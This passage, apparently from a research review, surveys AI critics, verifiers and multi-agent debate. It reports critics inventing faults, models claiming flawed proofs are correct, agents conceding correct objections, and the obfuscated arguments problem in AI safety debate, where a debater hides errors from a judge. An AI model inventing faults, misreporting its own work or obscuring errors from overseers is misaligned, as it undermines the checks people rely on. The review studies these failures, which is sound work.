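$$r^2 + 2\rho r < 3$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, the second can be up to 1.73 times as large as the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about 1.05. The contrary instruction is therefore useful if it makes the second set of errors different enough.

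This method doesn't carry over directly to a critic that approves or rejects work. Two estimates of an effect size can be wrong in opposite directions, so averaging them partly cancels the errors, but an approval and a forced objection can't be usefully averaged. The method would suit a critic that estimated the effect of tutoring from the papers, then estimated it again after assuming the first estimate was wrong. Repeated answers from one model correlate strongly, so it's unclear whether the second estimate would be different enough.

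The analogy with Nemeth's work is also weak. The arguments in the first experiment were identical, so it measured how listeners reacted to a dissenter's sincerity, not whether sincere people find better objections. Human advocates also face problems that models largely avoid. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue for positions they don't hold and may be disliked for constant opposition. A model will write a persuasive case for almost anything, so a contrarian pipeline is more likely to produce convincing but false objections than half-hearted ones.

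### When criticism damages correct work

A false objection does more harm if the producer acts on it. In *CriticAL* (2024), a language model criticised a statistical model that lacked one relevant variable, the floor on which a measurement was taken. A simple critic invented other problems and led the system to add irrelevant variables such as county and soil. Another critic had to express each suspected problem as a summary statistic that it could compare with the data, which led to fewer and better-targeted changes.

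In *Autoreason*, SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026) found similar damage on 150 competitive programming problems. Claude Haiku 3.5's programs got worse when it criticised and revised them. The paper's alternative lets fresh judges choose between the original, a revision and a combination of the two, with ties going to the original. It solved 40% of the problems, compared with 31% for picking the best of six attempts. With the stronger Haiku 4.5, every strategy solved 60%, so the damage may mainly affect weaker models.

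Snorkel AI tested newer models in *The self-critique paradox* (2025) and found larger effects, but the test's design exaggerates them. Five rounds of critique cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 98% to 57% on visual tasks where it had started well, and raised it from 0% to 60% on tasks it had failed. The company grouped the tasks by their initial scores. Some of the high and low scores will have been due to luck, so part of both changes would probably have appeared without any critique.

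Some pipelines try to limit the damage by calling in a contrarian only when the other agents agree quickly. Counsel's *What if your devil's advocate is making things worse?* reports that a permanent contrarian lowered the quality of its multi-model debates and that switching to this approach fixed the problem. It gives no data, and there seems to be no academic comparison of the two approaches. Using the contrarian less often saves computation, but quick agreement may also mean that the work is sound. In the tutoring example, the chance of a flaw is 14% when the active critic doesn't object. If a second critic has the same error rates and makes unrelated mistakes, its objection raises that chance to only 36%, compared with 60% for an objection on a first pass.

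### Training on inserted bugs

Developers can also train a critic to object well, which requires some way to reward it for finding real faults rather than inventing them. OpenAI did this with planted errors when training CriticGPT, a model from 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained a GPT-4-based critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

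CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. Training on inserted bugs seems to have been essential. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

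The trained critic still invented problems, and critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques and selecting the one with the highest value of

$$R + \lambda n$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages criticised, and $\lambda$ sets how much to favour longer critiques. Raising $\lambda$ finds more bugs at the cost of more inventions. Contractors who edited the critic's output caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer inventions.

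OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", and asked people to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. They agreed in 24% of those cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Most of the difference probably reflects real errors, but reading a persuasive critique may also have influenced some ratings.

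### Checking the faults that a verifier reports

A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason, and training that rewards only the verdict will not correct this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, encountered the problem when training a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists a proof's faults and scores it 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. If experts gave the proof a score of $s$ and the verifier gives it $s'$, the basic reward is

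$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

If a proof deserves 0 and the verifier gives it 0, the reward is 1, even if every fault on the list is imaginary. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, which they call a meta-verifier, on experts' assessments of such lists. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The full reward multiplies the parts together:

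$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The format term requires the verifier to format its answer correctly. If the verifier gives the correct score but invents every fault it lists, its reward is now zero, because $R_{\text{meta}}$ is zero.

With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. An independent assessment by mathematicians would be better evidence.

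Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues used such checks to label new training proofs automatically. They ran many verifiers on each proof and had several meta-verifiers check any faults reported. A proof received a low score only if enough analyses with confirmed faults supported that score, and a full score only if no attempt found a legitimate fault. They sent uncertain cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

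They also trained the model that writes the proofs to criticise its own work honestly. The proof's score made up 76% of the model's reward, and its self-assessment made up the other 24%. If a proof was fatally flawed, the model could still earn 0.24 by describing the flaws accurately, but it would earn nothing if it declared the proof perfect. Before this training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws.

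Training on ordinary human reviews looks much less promising. Zubeldia and colleagues tested OpenReviewer-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. It found 1.1% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 1.7% in papers on machine learning, the field its training reviews came from. Conference reviews may contain too few specific, confirmed errors to teach a model to find them, though the model's small size could also explain much of the result.

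## How disagreement disappears when critics exchange arguments

Two critics that review the tutoring synthesis separately may reach different verdicts, and some pipelines resolve this through open debate. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons and may change its own answer. Ideally, only good objections persuade the other agents. But a critic can give way to a bad argument, as one did when it withdrew its report of a real bug after a confident rebuttal. Either way the debate ends in agreement, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the critics accepted the better argument.

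### From separate answers to one verdict

Most of the experiments use roughly the same procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its answer.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and explanations.
3. Each agent answers again, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The majority answer wins, or a separate judge reads the debate and chooses.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) ran five rounds of debate between two or three agents, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off. The agents answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). The prompt offered each agent the others' solutions "as additional advice" and did not ask it to look for mistakes in them.

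Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate (DCR). It covers only debates in which the first answers differ and at least one of them is right. A debate collapses if it does not end with every agent giving the right answer:

$$\text{DCR} = \frac{|(NA_{\text{final}} \cup ND_{\text{final}} \cup PD_{\text{final}}) \cap PD_0|}{|PD_0|}$$

$PD_0$ is the set of debates in which the agents disagree at the start and at least one is right. The other three sets contain debates that end badly, with the agents all agreeing on a wrong answer ($NA$), still disagreeing with none of them right ($ND$), or still disagreeing with at least one right ($PD$).

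Suppose three critics must label claims in the tutoring synthesis as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the papers. On ten claims, they disagree at first and at least one critic has the right label. After the debate, they agree on the right label for four claims and on a wrong label for three. They remain split on the other three, though two of the three critics have the right label on two of those. The DCR counts both the wrong agreements and the splits, so it is 6/10, or 60%. But a majority vote would label six of the ten claims correctly, including two that the DCR counts as collapsed.

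A judge changes the count because it has to decide, which leaves no dispute open. If it chose the right label for those same two claims, the DCR would fall to 40% without any critic having changed its mind. Rates with and without a judge are therefore hard to compare. The table gives the range across the combinations of models that Yao and colleagues tested:

| Debate | DCR without a judge | DCR with a judge |
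|---|---|---|
| Two agents, MMLU-Pro | 55–63% | 37–46% |
| Two agents, CommonsenseQA | 80–86% | 36–41% |
| Three agents, MMLU-Pro | 27–37% | 31–51% |
| Three agents, CommonsenseQA | 43–52% | 39–59% |

The two-agent rates without a judge are high partly because two agents who disagree have no majority, so every unresolved dispute counts against them. These disputes were also a minority of the questions. In two-agent debates on MMLU-Pro, collapsed disputes made up about 10% of all questions.

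With three agents, adding a judge raised the collapse rate in five of eight comparisons, yet accuracy rose in all eight. This is possibly because the collapse rates with and without a judge cover different disputes, with the judged rate covering only those still open when the judge decides. The published percentages are weak evidence for this. All eight three-agent rates with a judge match fractions with denominators below 40 (59.09% is 13 out of 22, for example), whereas five of the eight without a judge need a denominator above 100. If the judged rates are based on so few disputes, the increases may be due to chance.

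Debates between two copies of Qwen and one of Llama were also more accurate on MMLU-Pro than Qwen alone, scoring 73.0% compared with 66.5%. But Yao and colleagues do not report what a simple vote among the three agents' first answers would have scored, so the discussion may have contributed little to the gain.

### Agreeable and combative debaters

Yao and colleagues also gave debaters one of eight personas, ranging from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". They told the peacemaker to please the other agents even if that meant being less accurate. They told the troublemaker to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, which is much milder than an instruction to be contrarian.

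The paper recommends mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, but its results support this only in some settings. In three-agent debates on CommonsenseQA, the best group had one peacemaker and two troublemakers. When Qwen debated Llama, the best pair was two troublemakers. Two peacemakers gave the worst result when Qwen debated itself. The judge's persona made little difference.

The gains from personas were small. Across 81 combinations of personas, the Qwen–Llama pair scored between 79.0% and 82.1% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 81.0% without personas. Picking the best of 81 on the same questions would produce some improvement by luck. A single Qwen model scored 85.5% without any debate. Personas mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations differed by up to 5.9 points. Avoiding very agreeable critics therefore seems more useful than searching for an ideal mix.

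### Debating compared with reconsidering alone

An agent that changes its answer after reading other opinions might have changed it anyway if asked to think again. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B). The teams answered hard questions in mathematics (GSM-Hard) and in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting (MMLU-Hard).

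Each team answered in three rounds and then voted. In the debate condition, every agent saw the answers and reasoning of its nine peers. In the self-correction control, each agent saw only its own previous answer and reconsidered it. In the other control, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems to test whether extra text alone affected their answers.

| Test | Model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
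|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to read its peers' reasoning. On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen agent told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% with 619 tokens per question, while the debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. But on GSM-Hard, the single agent did much worse than the debating team (43.5%).

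Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to conformity, and report that agents adopted the previous round's majority answer up to 85.5% of the time. But this figure counts every agent whose answer matched the majority's, including those that gave that answer from the start. It comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where the agents already agreed 87.2% of the time in the first round, so it does not show that many agents switched to the majority answer.

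Comparing debate with the self-correction control gives better evidence of false consensus. Qwen's final agreement on MMLU-Hard was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after self-correction, although the debating teams were less accurate. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, but they agreed with one another less than in the control. Reading unrelated text also lowered Ministral's accuracy compared with self-correction, so much of the problem may have been the extra reading.

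The teams also discarded right answers. After Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard, at least one agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this difference the oracle gap. Ten agents guessing among four options will often include a right answer by luck, so a large gap does not by itself show that debate does harm. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger after self-correction than after debate for all three models.

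The clearest evidence that debate can lose correct answers comes from 100 cases that Ministral solved through self-correction but not through debate. In 96 of them, at least one debating agent was right in the first round, and in 56, most of the team was.

### What the other agents' reasons add

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of reconsidering an answer from the effects of seeing other agents' answers and reading their reasoning. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On the questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate conditions. Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the others' answers, and 51% when they also read the reasoning.

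A vote on the agents' first answers was right 76.22% of the time. This rose to 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone. It was also 77.35% after they read one another's reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Someone counting answer changes in an ordinary debate would have attributed the gain to the discussion, even though reconsidering alone also produced it.

The other agents did influence individual answers, slightly more often for the better. Hao and colleagues measured how often agents changed their answers, adjusting for how many peers shared their first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33% of those that were wrong and had at least one right peer switched to a right answer, while about 24% of those that were right switched to a wrong one. These figures rose to 40% and 32% when agents also read their peers' reasons, so the reasons made them easier to persuade but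 no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a further test, the researchers fixed how many of an agent's four peers were right:

| Peers with the right answer | The agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

A contrarian critic is often the only dissenter, and these results suggest that it will usually fail to persuade the others. If one of five critics notices the six papers missing from the tutoring synthesis, the other four may still outvote it after a discussion. The comparison is imperfect because an objection that names six papers is easier to check than a choice of option given without reasons.

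An agent that gives way may not have changed its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models after they had yielded to a wrong majority and found that they still represented a premise behind their original answer, even when they could no longer see that answer. Hiding the answer also made one model, Qwen3.5-4B, give in 89% of the time instead of 8%, so a debating critic should probably be able to see its first verdict.

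### When a small bias takes over

Whether debate helps on average depends partly on how agents respond to one another. Suppose each agent either keeps its answer or copies a randomly chosen peer, whether or not that peer is right. Individual groups will drift towards agreement, but if $p_t$ is the share of right answers in round $t$, the expected share in the next round is unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t$$

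*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a more general proof by Choi and colleagues that debate is neutral in expectation under symmetry. It also describes a proof by Hu and colleagues that, under different assumptions, debate can beat a majority vote.

Agents that respond more strongly to a majority can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with an equation that physicists use for magnets:

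$$m(t+1) = \tanh[\beta(J\,m(t)+h)]$$

Each agent chooses between two answers, coded as +1 and −1, and $m(t)$ is the average answer in round $t$. The group is evenly split at $m = 0$ and unanimous for +1 at $m = 1$. $J$ is how strongly agents conform to the group's current average, and $h$ is the preference each agent would have on its own. $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise in the agents' choices, so when $\beta$ is high, agents closely follow the group average and their own preference. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

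When $m$ and $h$ are small, tanh hardly changes its input, so the equation becomes approximately

$$m(t+1) \approx \beta J\,m(t) + \beta h$$

Each round therefore multiplies the group's existing lean by $\beta J$ and adds a small push in the preferred direction. If $\beta J$ is below 1, the lean settles at a modest level. If it is above 1, the lean grows until nearly everyone agrees. The table shows the share of agents choosing the preferred answer when the group starts evenly split and $\beta h$ is only 0.05:

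| $\beta J$ | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 52% | 67% | 97% | 98% |

Above the threshold, the starting majority can also outweigh the agents' own preference. With $\beta J = 2$ and the same $h$, if 70% of the agents start with the answer they don't prefer, about 98% end up choosing it. $h$ has the same effect whether it reflects a bias or a tendency to be right, so strong conformity can amplify a slight advantage for the truth as well as a slight bias against it.

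In Okawa's version for language models, $\beta$ is the inverse of the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising the temperature lowers $\beta J$ and weakens the pull towards consensus. Showing each agent fewer of the others' answers has a similar effect. In small groups, random variation turns the threshold into a gradual change.

Mixing models helps because they respond differently to the same majority, so their average response changes less abruptly. Okawa compared groups of three identical models with a group of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. As the imposed bias varied, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed group.

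In the main experiments, low temperatures turned weak biases into near-unanimity, as predicted. But the tasks had no right answers (choosing between the symbols O and I, or assigning jobs to Jane or John), so the experiments show how groups form a shared bias, not how they lose a correct objection. The fit is also imperfect. Okawa's estimates of conformity were negative for the GPT models, which is hard to reconcile with the strong consensus that GPT-4.1 Nano reached at low temperatures.

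Okawa also tested panels of identical models that compared pairs of chatbot answers. At temperatures below about 0.5, panels of GPT-3.5 quickly came to favour GPT-3.5's own answers, and their agreement with human raters fell. Giving the judges different temperatures raised agreement with human raters from 86.9% to 87.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

Raising the temperature did little to help Bertalanič and Fortuna's debating teams on questions with right answers. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered Qwen's first-round agreement on GSM-Hard from 58.4% to 49.5%, but after three rounds agreement reached 83.5% and 82.5% at the two settings, and accuracy barely changed. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that mixing small models did not reliably help. Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0% in debate on GSM-Hard, far above a team of either model alone, but the other three mixed debates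 scored below a team of the better model alone.

### Feedback on research papers

Multiple-choice tests differ greatly from reviewing a synthesis. Havranek and Irsova (2026) ran a closer test in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* For 44 meta-analyses in economics, the researchers who wrote them ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful each was for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model, and the other two came from the debate tools mad-research and paper-workshop. All three had the same length and format, and the researchers did not know which was which.

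Havranek and Irsova had built both debate tools and expected them to win. The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it an average of 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). Paper-workshop also used about thirty times as many tokens.

AI judges ranked the reports differently. Gemini, whose model family had written none of them, would have ranked paper-workshop first. Authors and AI judges disagreed even more about real referee reports from journals. Authors who remembered theirs usually ranked it first and never last, while three AI judges almost always ranked it last.

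This is good evidence that more discussion doesn't necessarily produce more useful feedback, and that an AI judge can reverse the result. It is weaker evidence about finding errors, because authors may find a report useful even if it misses a serious flaw, and may prefer feedback that is easy to act on.

Studies that rely on AI judges therefore need some caution. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) tested RoundtableReview, in which reviewers with different roles discuss a paper and take a weighted vote. In one comparison, papers revised with its feedback beat those from another system, AI Scientist-v2, in all six combinations of writing model and judge. The benefit may be real, since this study scored the revised papers, whereas Havranek and Irsova's participants ranked the feedback itself. But the evaluation relied largely on AI judges, which may prefer changes that human authors value less.

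### Where debate does help

Early studies reported that debate improved arithmetic and strategic reasoning, according to *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025). A later comparison, *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler single-agent methods.

The largest favourable result comes from Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They ran 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each between three copies of the same model, using 14 models. Debate turned a correct majority into a wrong one 253 times. Stopping every debate after the first answers would have prevented 251 of those losses, but it would also have prevented 804 corrections, so debating gained a net 553 questions, or about eight percentage points.

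Some of that gain may come from a weak first vote. When three agents gave three different answers, the researchers broke the tie alphabetically, so some corrections replaced an arbitrary choice. The researchers also compared the final answers with the first vote, not with the answers agents would give after reconsidering alone. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reconsidering alone accounted for the whole gain.

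A follow-up by Li and colleagues compared peer debate with private revision in 11 reasoning-model setups, and debate produced more correct answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna had found the opposite with older small models. They also ran a small test of a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, with mixed results. It scored 90% after debate and 87% after self-correction on MMLU-Hard, but debate did slightly worse on GSM-Hard. Reasoning models may therefore gain more from discussion, although these tests don't establish why.

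The risk also differs greatly between models. In Li and colleagues' debates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers about equally often, but Sonnet's panel lost 2.2% of its correct majorities and Llama's lost 8.5%. Among the Qwen models, the loss ranged from 5% to 48%. How often a critic changes its answer is therefore a poor predictor of whether debate will help.

A debate can't select a right answer that nobody proposes. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, about half of the agents that had kept a wrong answer when reconsidering alone had no peer with the right answer to learn from. *When Debate Helps* (2026) adds that the final decision must do more than count how many agents repeat an answer, or a popular mistake will still win. Critics that share the same blind spots miss the same right answers, and a majority vote can then select the mistake most of them repeat.

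A judge can meet the second requirement if it checks the arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that debate between stronger models improved the verdicts of weaker judges in code, logic and mathematics, but only above a certain level of ability. With a pair of recent Claude Opus models, the gain over advice from a single model was about 11 percentage points on logic problems. Judges that did not benefit tended to summarise the arguments without checking them.

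Dividing the work may also help agents propose answers that one reader would miss. On legal questions, *L-MAD* (2026) found that a single agent often settled on the main clause and overlooked an exception, while several agents could split the analysis and combine separate provisions. Critics reviewing the tutoring synthesis could similarly divide the forty papers, each reading ten in detail before the discussion. Each critic would then have findings to share that the others could not have known. Most of the multiple-choice experiments gave every agent the same question and no outside sources, so agents could offer each other only different arguments.

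## Debate rules that make conceding harder

In the open debates described so far, a critic can drop a correct objection without giving a reason. Some protocols try to prevent this by requiring evidence before anyone drops an objection, telling agents to keep their answers until they find an error, fixing each side's position in advance, or rewarding a critic for winning. Each of these rules can also protect false objections.

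### Adversarial Review step by step

Qiu and Gill designed Adversarial Review for code. It has a producer, a reviewer (R) that looks for bugs, and a critic (C) that checks the review. It works as follows:

1. The producer writes a version of the code, or of a plan for it, and keeps a log of changes.
2. R reads that version and writes a review that either approves it or asks for changes.
3. C, in a fresh session, reads the same material and the review. It checks whether R's objections are real and whether R missed anything.
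4. If C disagrees, R replies with a new review and C checks again. This inner loop ends when they agree, or after five rounds.
5. If R found no faults and C agreed at once, the protocol accepts the work. Otherwise the producer edits it and the outer loop starts again at step 2.

The work stays frozen during steps 2 to 4, so R and C always argue about the same text, and the producer can't start fixing a fault while it's still disputed whether the fault exists.

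The stopping rule partly protects against concession. If C objects and then gives in, the agreed review may list no faults, but the work must still go through another round, where a new critic might notice the same bug. The protection is limited because the producer doesn't know what to fix and the number of outer rounds is capped (at two for the plan and two for the code in one experiment). A general-purpose version of the instructions allows seven inner rounds and then refers the dispute to the user, which at least keeps the objection visible.

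### The bug that a rebuttal removed

Qiu and Gill tested the inner loop without the outer loop, so nothing could recover an objection once C had dropped it. They used SWE-PRBench, the set of 100 pull requests that Kumar used to test how context affects reviews. GPT-5.2 compared each comment with what human reviewers had written.

The test included the case described earlier, in which R approved a change, C raised a real bug, and C then gave in to a confident rebuttal that made only a general argument about the file. The final review's F1 on that pull request was 0.286. MARS, a rival method, found the bug and scored 0.667. In MARS, three reviewers work separately and another agent weighs their reports, so no reviewer has to answer a rebuttal.

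The original rules made this false consensus easy. C could only agree or disagree, and only agreement would end the exchange before the cap. R could reject an objection without evidence. In another case, the same pressure to agree let weak objections through. R reported one real bug and two or three doubtful ones, and C accepted them all and added a speculative one. GPT-5.2 classed three of the five comments as fabricated.

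The revised prompt replaced C's two verdicts with three:

| C's verdict | When C should use it | What R must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every objection is real and nothing is missing | Keep every objection unchanged |
| Disagree, with evidence | C can cite code to support its disagreement | Revise or drop the disputed objection |
| Disagree, with a concern | C has a doubt but no code to cite | Cite code that confirms the objection and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

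These replies mostly cover disputes about R's objections, but in the dropped-bug case R had none. For that case, another line in R's prompt requires R to include any bug that C adds and R missed, whichever verdict C chose. The exchange should now go as follows. R approves the change, C disagrees and names the bug, R adds it to the review and asks for changes, and C agrees. The bug then reaches the final review. Even if R treated the bug as only a concern, R would have to cite code that refuted it before dropping it.

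The new rules leave two gaps. C can still change its verdict to "agree" without evidence, even though C was the one that gave in. R also has to include any bug that C adds, so C's speculative addition in the other case would probably still be included. Qiu and Gill do not report how the revised prompt handled either case.

A similar rule would suit the tutoring synthesis. If one critic objects that it omits six papers with null results, the other could remove the objection only by quoting the passage that discusses those papers or the client's instruction to exclude them.

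### How strong the evidence is

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role in these experiments:

| Test | One model | MARS | Adversarial Review, two verdicts | Adversarial Review, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, 105 programming tasks | 77% solved | 82% | 87% | not reported |
| SWE-PRBench, 100 pull requests | F1 of 0.495 | 0.501 | 0.457 | 0.533 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 software issues | 71.6% solved | 72.6% | 75.2% | not reported |

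Only the SWE-PRBench row tests the three verdicts. With them, Adversarial Review rose from the lowest F1 of the four methods to the highest, though its lead over a single reviewer is only 0.038. Qiu and Gill wrote the verdicts after studying failures on the same benchmark and report no test on new pull requests, so some of the gain may come from fitting the prompt to these cases. They also report only F1, so it isn't clear whether the new prompt found more bugs or produced fewer false objections.

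On LiveCodeBench, Adversarial Review solved about ten more tasks than one model working alone. If the two methods were equally good and their results independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The comparison with MARS is less certain, because the paper lists MARS at 82% in its table and 85% in its text. The table is probably right, because its figure matches the five-point lead over MARS that the text reports for Adversarial Review.

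On SWE-bench Verified, the protocol solved 18 more issues than the single model and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one of those 18, C noticed that R had accepted a fix for a symptom, and the producer then repaired the cause. In a different issue, R asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. C did not dismiss the question as irrelevant, the producer changed code that the issue hadn't mentioned, and the patch failed its tests. The single model's simpler patch had passed.

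### Keeping an answer until an error appears

In Adversarial Review, an agent needs evidence to drop an objection, while *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) requires evidence before an agent changes its answer. The prompt warns each agent that some of the others may be malicious. The agent must identify specific errors in the others' reasoning and check whether it has made the same ones before deciding whether to change its answer. It must not adopt an answer just because most agents prefer it, and it must keep its own if it can't tell whether the others are right.

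Free-MAD also drops the requirement to agree. It scores every answer that appears during the debate and picks the one with the highest score. An answer gains 20 points for each agent that starts with it. In later rounds, it gains $20f$ points for each agent that keeps it and $30f$ for each agent that switches to it, and loses $25f$ for each agent that abandons it. Here $f = 1/(k+1)$ in round $k$, counting the first answers as round 0.

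Suppose two critics approve the tutoring synthesis, a third objects, and they debate for one round:

| What happens in the debate | Score for approval | Score for the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes position | 60 | 30 |
| The objector gives in | 75 | 7.5 |
| One approving critic is persuaded | 37.5 | 45 |

A lone critic can't win by holding out. If it gives in, the change is scored as evidence that its objection was wrong, even if it only yielded to a confident reply. This scoring makes sense only if agents usually change their answers for good reasons.

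Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the scoring separately:

| Instruction to agents | How the answer is chosen | Accuracy, one round | Accuracy, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | Majority vote | 54.1% | 62.7% |
| Keep your answer unless you find an error | Majority vote | 55.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary debate | Score | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Keep your answer unless you find an error | Score | 64.4% | 70.4% |

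(The one-round figures average eight sets of questions and the two-round figures six, so they can't be compared with each other.)

Telling agents to hold their ground made little difference when a vote decided the result, and most of the gain came from the scoring. The comparison doesn't include a simple vote on the agents' first answers, so some of that gain may come from giving weight to answers that the debate would otherwise have discarded. The tests used older models, mostly in groups that combined Qwen1.5-7B with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, and most test sets had only 80 questions.

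The instruction to look for specific errors can also lead agents to report errors that don't exist. In one of the paper's examples, one agent correctly decoded a short message as "ENCRYPTED WORD". Another agent, following the new prompt, called this a mistake and insisted that the second word also decoded to "ENCRYPTED".

### Fixed opposing sides

A stricter design assigns each agent a side. It comes from research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so an agent that concedes a decisive point can expect to lose.

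Their theoretical argument compares debate with complexity classes in computer science. A judge with limited (polynomial) time who checks an answer directly can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could handle problems in PSPACE, which includes NP and is thought to be much larger. Roughly, this works because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one small claim, so the judge doesn't have to check the whole argument. In the tutoring synthesis, a dispute about the overall conclusion might narrow to whether the omitted papers matter, and then to the effect size in one table.

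Irving and colleagues also ran a small test in which agents competed to convince an image classifier by revealing a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later experiments used written arguments. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a common design. Two debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue for different answers to a question about it, using verified quotations. The judge hasn't read the story. Researchers usually compare this design with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

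By 2024, the results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the story, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves, and that another 2024 study, on tasks such as mathematics, code and logic, found smaller gains over consultancy. Much of the early benefit may therefore have come from quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Quoting evidence is still useful to a client who has read the tutoring synthesis but not the forty papers.

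*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters improved judges' accuracy. Earlier attempts had produced no significant gain.

When debaters are assigned sides, one of them must defend something false, so the method works best if true positions are easier to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support for this, since models were most persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But they could produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments for the opposite view, so a well-constructed objection is not necessarily sincere.

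### When nobody can find the flaw

Narrowing the dispute can fail if a debater hides an error in a complicated argument. The opposing critic may correctly object that the argument is wrong but lose the debate because it can't locate the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

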